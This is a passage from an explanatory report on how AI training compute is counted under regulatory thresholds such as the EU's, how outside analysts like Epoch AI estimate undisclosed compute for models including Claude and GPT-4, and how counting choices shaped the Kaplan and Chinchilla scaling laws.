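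Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving synthetic data out of the count. They count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating an ordinary synthetic dataset does neither, because another team could use the same dataset to train a different model.

They also had practical reasons. It is hard to tell which texts in a dataset came from a model, or which model produced them. A rule that counted data made in-house but not data bought elsewhere would also give different totals to two companies with the same dataset. They acknowledged that the recital supported the opposite view, and the Commission followed the recital.

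Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. In a post written jointly with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o, a stronger model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case, but that much compute is easily enough to move a model across a threshold.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A company could exploit this exemption by publishing a dataset it had just generated and then leaving the compute used to generate it out of its total. Having to share the data with competitors should discourage most companies from doing this, but the guidelines contain no rule against it.

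Nobody disputes that reinforcement learning belongs in the total, but older rules were vague about training after pretraining. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found it unclear whether the 2023 US order counted fine-tuning. They recommended counting it once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning in the invented project used 1 unit of compute against 6 for pretraining, or about 17%, which is above that threshold.

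A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss most of the computation in some kinds of reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so the updates were less than 1% of the total. The search counts under their second question, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that was playing.

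The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues would count it as part of the project. Epoch AI also considers the exclusion a gap, because the quality of the scores largely determines what a model learns, and a developer may generate millions of responses to build a good reward model.

### Teacher models

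In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. The student may train on text the teacher generated, or on the scores the teacher assigned to each possible next token. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce the outputs, and to train the student.

A total that covers only the student can be very misleading. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation has since become common among leading developers. Meta, for example, trained the small and medium Llama 4 models using a larger model, Behemoth.

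Casper and colleagues call leaving teachers out of the count the "distillation loophole". A developer could use most of its compute on a teacher that it never releases, train a student on the teacher's outputs with little compute, and report only the student. They consider closing this loophole important because a standard that left it open might have little effect.

The main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that newspapers widely reported cost about $6 million to train. DeepSeek calculated the figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This covered the model's official training, including post-training. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but many people read it as the cost of the whole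 project.

Casper and colleagues also note that the $6 million does not include the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled to help produce V3. They conclude that narrow accounting made the project look far cheaper than it was.

The example shows that a headline figure can leave out a teacher model, but it is weaker evidence that the teacher's training added a lot of compute. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a sister model, used about a fifth of the base model's pretraining compute. If V3's teacher was similar, counting all of its training would count V3's pretraining twice, and counting only the additional work would raise V3's total by roughly 20%. The excluded research and experiments may well have used more compute than that, though DeepSeek did not publish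 a figure for them.

The double counting would be worse with several students. If the teacher in the invented project had five students and each one's total included all 8 units, the five totals would contain 40 units of teacher training, although the company performed only 8. The company could divide the 8 units among the students, but then each student's total would fall whenever the company trained another one. Casper and colleagues do not solve this problem, but they suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, which would avoid part of it.

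Erben and colleagues object that nobody can yet measure how much of a teacher model's compute contributes to the student's capability. If the teacher is already trained and only produces outputs, they would count the compute used to run it but not the compute used to train it. If two models train together and each improves the other, they would count the training of both.

The Commission excludes the training of "parent" models used in distillation from the count but gives no reason. Yet *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), says that under the same guidelines the original model's compute carries over to its distilled versions. The confusion probably comes from another passage in the guidelines, which treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as part of one model's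 lifecycle and mentions distillation as an example.

The two passages are compatible if they apply to different cases. When a company shrinks its own large model into a smaller one without a new pretraining run, the small version is arguably still the same model and keeps the original's total. The student in the invented project had its own pretraining run, so it looks like a separate model, and its teacher would be excluded. If the Commission treated the student and teacher as one model, the total would be 15.5 instead of 7.5.

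Pistillo and Villalobos are concerned about teachers that are below a threshold, since then neither model attracts attention. They propose that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model in this way. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as having used up to 2 × 10^25. This multiplier requires no records from the teacher, but it is crude. At its maximum, it would turn the 7 units of pretraining and reinforcement learning in the invented project into 70, more than three times all the compute the company used.

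### Open resources and combined models

Most developers use some data or models that others have released for free. Casper and colleagues leave out the compute behind these resources because records of how they were made are often inconsistent, and because the capabilities of an open model are already available to everyone. They would make an exception for a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the six months before a project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it and count only the compute used after that.

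They say the Forum makes the same exclusion, although the principles in its brief do not mention open resources. The Commission exempts public synthetic data, but it says that a developer who starts from existing parameters should include the compute used to produce them, and it makes no exception for open models.

Suppose a company starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and adds 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP of its own training. The Commission's method gives 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Casper and colleagues' method gives 0.5 × 10^25. The larger number is a better guide to the model's capabilities, but the smaller one better reflects the company's own work. Under a separate test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company takes on legal duties of its own only if it added more than a third of the original model's training compute.

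Developers also combine separately trained models. The Forum adds up the compute of all the parts if the developer then trains the combination further so that the parts learn to work together. If the parts only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate filter that blocks unsafe answers, the Forum counts the compute of each one separately. Casper and colleagues object to this rule because a developer could keep the parts separate to stay below a threshold. They would count all the work behind the finished system.

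Developers can also merge several models into one by averaging their parameters. The Commission counts the training of every model in the average. Erben and colleagues would count any shared pretraining only once and add the work specific to each version. If two versions share 6 units of pretraining and each has 1 unit of fine-tuning, their method gives 8 units, while adding the two full totals would give 14.

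The rules are less certain when a developer builds a larger model from finished ones. Erben and colleagues ask whether joining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts makes a model of 10^26 FLOP. They recommend counting only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because joining existing models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, and say regulators should change the rule if that happens. The Commission did not adopt their approach, and its wording suggests that developers should count the full sum.

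### Safety work

To avoid discouraging safety work, Casper and colleagues let developers leave out any work done only to reduce risks to society, unless it also makes the model more capable. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national security risks.

The Commission has no general exemption for safety work. It excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but includes all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so training a model to refuse criminal requests counts. The guidelines do not mention filtering harmful data, which is neither diagnostic nor a parameter update. It probably doesn't count, because the AI Act counts activities intended to enhance capabilities.

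Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training from the count. Methods that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and the two effects are hard to separate. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Casper and colleagues recognise the problem and would require each exemption to have a written justification that an auditor could check.

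In the invented project, the exemption removes 0.1 of the 19.1 units. Safety work this small will rarely determine whether a model passes a threshold, so counting it would discourage only a few companies from doing it. The exemption matters more as safety work uses more computing power, but companies would then also be more tempted to label ordinary training as safety work.

### How much error the rules allow

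The Forum lets a developer knowingly leave small operations out of a formula if together they change the total by less than 5%. The Commission accepts an error of 30% in the whole estimate, including one made before training begins, when a company cannot know exactly how the run will go. The developer must still document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Casper and colleagues also allow reasonable estimates, which they compare to the "fair value" estimates accountants use for assets without a clear market price. They leave it to regulators or standards bodies to decide how large an error is tolerable.

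The Commission permits a 30% margin of error, so the true amount behind a reported 7.5 units could be anything from 5.25 to 9.75, and the invented project stays below 10^26 across that range. A reported 8 would be ambiguous, because the true amount could be 10.4, which is over the threshold. Any model reported at between about 0.77 and 1.43 times a threshold could be on either side of it. The margin also covers the confusion over utilisation described earlier, since 9 is only 20% more than 7.5.

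Erben and colleagues compared the two ways of calculating compute for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggested requiring both calculations and averaging them, and letting developers skip detailed records for minor items that together made up less than 20% of the total. A regulator could still ask about any item that seemed risky. The cut-off is generous in this example, where reinforcement learning and synthetic data together make up exactly 20% of the Commission's total of 7.5. If either had been slightly smaller, the company could have left both out of its detailed records.

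### What a simple sum leaves out

Even if everyone adopted the same rules, the total might be a weaker indicator of a model's capability than it used to be. Epoch AI argues that when legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning. Compute used for one of these can have a very different effect from the same amount used for pretraining.

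Epoch AI's main example compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that spending the same amount on extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

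OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more compute on each answer, so reasoning training cannot account for all of its improvement. But whatever the explanation for o1, if one company uses 7 units of compute on pretraining alone and another uses 6 on pretraining and 1 on reasoning training, they will report the same total even though their models may differ a great deal.

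Small amounts of compute can also matter. Erben and colleagues looked at a round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer evaluators like, for the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu, an open model. The round took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around 80,000 times less than the original training. That is smaller than any sensible error margin on the total, but it raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

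Synthetic data and distillation also make the total a weaker measure of a model, because their value comes largely from compute counted toward another model. Including the teacher's compute raises the total but does not make it a much better measure of the student. A student trained with 7 units of compute, whose teacher was trained with 8, is not equivalent to a model pretrained with 15. Epoch AI's published estimates include pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data, so they are not directly comparable with totals calculated under the Commission's rules.

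None of these totals include compute used after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute can often match the performance of a model trained with about 100 times more compute. They want regulators to take this into account, but *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law imposes duties on inference.

Epoch AI suggests that regulators keep using compute, since the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that use the most, but combine the total with tests of what the models can do. It also suggests regulating whole organisations, which would make it less important to decide which model a piece of research belongs to.

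### The itemised report

Casper and colleagues want developers to give regulators an itemised report along with the total. The report would have a separate six-part entry for each activity in data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and testing. The table shows what the company in the invented project might write about its synthetic data.

| Part of the entry | Why it is there | Invented example |
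|---|---|---|
| What the activity was and its purpose | Shows whether the work belongs to this model | The teacher model wrote 5 trillion tokens of practice problems, and the company kept 1 trillion for pretraining |
| Use of open resources | Supports any exemption for free data or models | None |
| Whether the only purpose was to reduce risk | Supports any exemption for safety work | No, the data was meant to improve reasoning |
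| Estimates and the reasons for them | Separates measurements from assumptions | Token count from logs; GPU-hours estimated by assuming H100 chips at 10% utilisation |
| Calculation | Lets an auditor repeat it | 2 × 500 billion parameters × 5 trillion tokens; 14 million GPU-hours × $2 |
| Final compute and cost | Goes into the project's totals | 5 × 10^24 FLOP; $28 million |

The entry includes the 4 trillion tokens that the company threw away. If the company had counted only the tokens it kept, the entry would have been 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the real amount, and a regulator who saw only the project's total could not have noticed the omission.

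The report lists spending as well as compute because Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for each. A company can pay people to write training data, which is expensive but uses almost no compute, or have a model generate it, which is cheap but uses a lot. With only one threshold, a company could shift its work towards whichever kind the law did not measure. They also want regulators to review the thresholds and rules as often as every three to six months, because new training methods will introduce kinds of work that nobody has classified yet.

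Casper and colleagues name two drawbacks. The first is the regulatory burden. Someone has to write and justify an entry for every activity, and a large project may have hundreds. The six-month clause for open releases and the justifications for safety work would add to this burden. The second is security. The single entry above reveals the size of an unreleased teacher model, the amount of synthetic data and the share that the company rejected, all of which a competitor would like to know. Regulators would have to store many such entries safely. The paper leaves regulators to decide whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

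The Commission asks for much less when a company notifies it of a model above the threshold. The company has to give only an estimate of the total, to two significant figures, and describe how it arrived at that estimate. This is easier to write and reveals less, but a regulator can't use it to recalculate the total under different rules. A middle course would be to report only the amount for each kind of work, like the seven figures for the invented project. Anyone with those amounts could work out all three totals, and recalculate them if the Commission changed its rule on teachers.

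## How outsiders estimate figures that companies withhold

Counting rules only help people who have the records, and companies keep those records private for most leading models. Everyone else relies on estimates. Epoch AI has the largest public collection of estimates, and its database covers more than 3,500 models going back to 1950.

### What companies disclose now

In December 2026, Bachler and colleagues at Our World in Data used this database to chart the training compute of notable AI models. Companies had reported only a few of the figures. Epoch AI had estimated the rest, and its estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie adds that about half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers could not make even a rough estimate. Most of the missing models are frontier models, the most advanced of their time. On the team's timeline of leading models, almost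 every model from the past year has no estimate.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) scored AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

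Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but the file does not include the number of training tokens, which the standard formula also requires. Open developers tend to disclose more than closed ones, though Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes DeepSeek and Meta, both major open developers, as quite opaque.

### From reported figures to guesses

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three labels. According to its methods page, *Estimation*, "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, in either direction, "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. These are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them. For a "Speculative" record, the top of the interval is almost a thousand times the bottom.

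The label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size together, and Epoch AI bases it on whichever is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute total can therefore get a poor label because the size of its training dataset is unknown.

The best estimates rely on figures that companies publish. Inflection AI gave the compute of its Inflection-2 model as 10^25 FLOP in the announcement. Epoch AI calculated the compute of Llama 3.1 405B by multiplying Meta's published parameter and token counts. It prefers this method to working from chips and time because the method needs no assumption about utilisation.

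When a company reports only its hardware, someone has to supply the missing factors. OpenAI wrote that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

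Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. If the true figure is in that range, an estimate that assumes any other value in the range is off by less than a factor of two and still counts as Confident. But one recent model, Reflection AI's Beam, averaged about 13% over its whole pretraining period. An analyst who had only Beam's GPU-hours and assumed 30–50% would have estimated 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.4 to 3.9 times the real total. The upper end is outside the Confident interval and above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

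A missing number format adds more uncertainty. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100, but not which number format they used. Epoch AI estimates that this alone could change the total by a factor of four, and it classes such cases as "Likely".

### Leaks, budgets and cluster sizes

For closed models, the number of chips and the length of the run usually come from leaks or passing remarks. In the best-known case, GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 30–50% utilisation, that comes to 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate, also based on hardware and duration, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

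The high and low estimates differ by less than a factor of two, yet Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. That seems right to me, because the calculation relies on a leak, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the figure of 25,000 chips is correct.

A company's total stock of chips is a weaker clue because it gives only an upper limit, which can rule out a very large model but can't distinguish between two smaller ones. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. Such a run looked unlikely, since OpenAI also needs chips for customers and experiments.

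Spending figures have the same weakness unless someone ties them to a particular model. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the estimated cost of OpenAI's research computing rises from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet the article concludes that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Most of the extra money went into experiments.

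Some estimates also rest on other estimates. Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI applied that percentage to its own estimate for GPT-4 and got 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then raised the figure to 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute. The adjustment is reasonable, but better training methods could also explain the higher scores. It moved the model from below the EU threshold to exactly on it.

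### Inference from benchmark scores

When a company discloses nothing useful about a training run, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's scores on standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to data from models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find how much compute would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

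Epoch AI tested this by hiding the compute of models with known totals and estimating it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.

| Hidden model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
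| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

An average error of a factor of 2.2 looks better than the factor of ten that Epoch AI allows for some hardware estimates. But I doubt the method is as accurate for the models that matter most, those from companies that keep their compute secret. It could only be tested on models with known compute, and these companies may also use training methods that the tested models lack.

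The table shows that the method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute because the model performed unusually well for the compute it used. The method also put Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of 10^25. It will overestimate the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently than the reference models.

Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the reference models came out, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

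Compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning techniques developed around 2024 can cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. A curve fitted to older models would still give an estimate of $202 million, about nine times too high. Epoch AI therefore does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models, which probably helps explain why so few recent leading models have any compute figure.

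For some models, outsiders estimate only whether training compute reached a threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 list of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP includes eight without a compute estimate, among them OpenAI's o1 and o3. For video generators, Epoch AI considered whether users preferred the results to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and whether the developer had enough chips for a larger run. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out.

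### Two Claude models, step by step

Anthropic has never published a compute total for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but comments from the company suggested that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI converted this into a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, but its entry does not explain how. The table below reconstructs a possible conversion, using assumed prices and Nvidia H100 chips, and shows how the uncertainties multiply.

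| Assumption | Low case | High case | Highest ÷ lowest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $20 million | $60 million | 3 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $4 | $2 | 6 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 10 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 20 |
| **Result** | **5.3 × 10^24 FLOP** | **1.1 × 10^26 FLOP** | **20** |

None of the four assumptions is extremely uncertain by itself, but together they produce a twentyfold spread. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so Epoch AI's narrower, ninefold range is reasonable. Knowing one more fact, such as the number of GPU-hours, would make the assumptions in the first two rows unnecessary.

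Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4, a larger model from 2025, and its notes describe an estimate based on comparisons with other models. It thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used about 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4. It put Claude Sonnet 4, which might be a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Opus 4 was larger still, so it probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI recorded a figure of 1.5 × 10^26.

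The only fact about Opus 4 itself in this chain is that it was the larger model. Epoch AI adds that Opus 4's compute could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but its estimates for those two, 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26, differ by a factor of about seven. The result also depends on the central estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25, which is near the top of the range in the notes. Starting from the bottom of that range and keeping the same proportions would give Opus 4 about 4.2 × 10^25, well below the 10^26 threshold instead of above it.

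Epoch AI estimates Opus 4's compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and labels the estimate Speculative. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, a much wider range than the fourfold one in the notes. A spreadsheet that lists only the estimate omits both ranges.

### A partial test of the estimates

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that these included some models that advanced the frontier of capability, and that some were well below the threshold. The table lists earlier estimates alongside that statement.

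| Model | Earlier estimate (FLOP) | Main basis | Released in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier models | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models | No |
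| Claude Opus 4.x | 3 × 10^26 | Hardware and the price of using the model | Some versions |

The first five estimates are Epoch AI's, and McCandlish's statement contradicts none of them. They concern models from 2024 and 2025, and four of the five are below 10^26 FLOP anyway. Epoch AI had also written in 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by its own estimate for GPT-4. The complaint therefore fits Epoch AI's published work rather poorly, whoever McCandlish had in mind.

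The Opus 4 figure now looks more doubtful. If leading Claude models from 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a little surprising for a 2025 model to have used 1.5 × 10^26. It is possible, though, since OpenAI apparently trained GPT-5 with a smaller run than GPT-4.5.

The last row is a better test. Vladimir Nesov, who posts compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov accepted that some Opus models were probably below 10^26 and revised the guess to 16-bit arithmetic and half as much hardware, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. Each change halves the estimate, bringing it to roughly 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the number format accounted for as much of the correction as the amount of hardware.

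Even this is not a conclusive refutation, because McCandlish did not name the models. Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more than 10^26. An upper limit also doesn't give the actual amounts, since models at 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 would both satisfy it.

Estimates also depend on the counting rules. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the figure also includes synthetic data or the training of teacher models, and an outsider who counted those would get a higher total without making a mistake.

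If companies published the total compute for each model, anyone could check whether nine out of ten true values fall inside Epoch AI's intervals, and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. For now, the evidence that outsiders overestimate Claude's compute is McCandlish's claim, one revised guess and a plausible mechanism. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though without access to their data. If so, benchmark-based estimates of Claude's compute would tend to be too high, as they were for DeepSeek-V2.

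### What bad estimates do to research

An analyst who overestimates a model's compute will underestimate algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) by the same factor, and vice versa. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 12 times the compute. If an analyst estimates that the company used 4 times as much, they will attribute the remaining factor of 3 to better methods. If the company actually used only twice as much, better methods contributed a factor of 6, twice the analyst's estimate.

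The bias in benchmark-based estimates grows as methods improve, so rising efficiency looks like rising compute. A constant bias would do little harm to the calculation of growth. If every estimate for a company were double the true figure, the growth from one model to the next would still be correct.

Random errors matter mainly when comparing individual models. Suppose two Confident estimates with independent errors suggest that a company's compute grew fourfold. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for that growth runs from a factor of about 0.85 to 19, so the compute may even have fallen. Across hundreds of models such errors largely cancel out, and long-run trends in the database are much more reliable than any single entry.

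Averaging doesn't fix circular evidence, though. If a researcher estimates compute from benchmark scores and then studies how benchmark scores depend on compute, the result will partly reproduce the curve used to make the estimates. Epoch AI warns against this and marks the affected entries so that researchers can remove them. But removing them also removes many closed models, so the remaining sample over-represents companies that publish their figures.

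Forecasts have the same gaps. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates from a database of known models to predict between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, and lists selection effects in the database among its limitations. Epoch AI notes that its own projected counts will probably be too low, because models just above a fixed threshold become less notable as the frontier advances and are less likely to enter the database. But if companies can build leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic now reports, fewer models would exceed that threshold.

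The latest data on AI progress show how much a compute figure would add. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In December, Kaplan (2026) presented Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

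Loss is a convenient measure for this purpose because it describes the model before reinforcement learning, so reasoning training does not complicate it. If loss falls faster, the cause could be larger training runs, better methods or both. With a compute total for each point, researchers could estimate how much of the fall scaling alone would have produced and attribute the rest to better methods. If they had to rely on outside estimates, which may be off by a factor of ten, the share they attributed to each cause could be almost anything.

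## What published project records have taught other developers

When developers publish how they counted their compute and what went wrong, other teams can check and reuse that information. In the clearest example, two leading labs gave conflicting advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Much of the conflict turned out to come from differences in what each lab had counted.

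### How a counting rule changed the scaling laws

Training compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves data to grow as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla model, put both exponents at about 0.50. With 100 times as much compute, a developer following Kaplan's rule would make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much data, while one following the Chinchilla rule would increase both tenfold.

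Developers used the earlier rule to decide the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Under DeepMind's own rule, the best size for the amount of computation used to train Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was only 40 to 70 billion. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with the same number of operations and more text. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher and needed about a quarter of the computation to run.

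BigScience, an international group of researchers, was already training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, when Chinchilla's scaling laws came out. It had planned to use 341 billion tokens, and *BLOOM* (2022) explains that the team added another 25 billion because of the new laws. The total of 366 billion was still only about a tenth of the 3.5 trillion tokens required by Chinchilla's rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

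DeepMind suspected that the two studies disagreed because Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted the learning rate (how far each training step changes the parameters) to the length of each run. In 2024, two groups of researchers found other causes.

Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song needed little beyond what the two papers had published to write *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embeddings and studied only small models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula for loss, removed the embeddings from the counts and simulated models of the sizes Kaplan had used. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.78 with a corrected set, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

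Leaving out embeddings distorts the size of the smallest models most. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, while one with 100 million has about 22 million. The second model is 21 times larger than the first in total, but looks 100 times larger when embeddings are left out. If data grows in proportion to total size, this difference alone raises the apparent exponent from 0.50 to 0.60. Most of the remaining increase comes from searching for the best model under a compute budget that doesn't count the embeddings.

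Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more computing power and analysed more than 900 training runs. They started from a setup like Kaplan's and corrected one thing at a time, on two collections of web text. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.

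| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | |
| Count the operations in the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | −0.147 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | −0.100 |
| Also tune batch size and other settings for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 | −0.095 |

The compute count left out the last layer, which scores every possible next token, so it missed about 10% of the operations in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some of the small models should have trained in total.

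Counting therefore accounts for about 43% of the gap in these experiments, and the training setup accounts for the rest. When Porian and colleagues tested DeepMind's explanation by matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length, the exponent fell by only about 0.03. Their final setup reached the Chinchilla result without any such schedule.

DeepMind's records had problems too. For its replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Epoch AI had to reconstruct part of the data from DeepMind's study before it could check the calculations. The constants DeepMind published for its loss formula imply an exponent of 0.46, while Epoch AI's corrected constants imply 0.51.

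Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that a standard formula did not reproduce the stated parameter count of any of the 50 models DeepMind listed. The differences averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. The recommended ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

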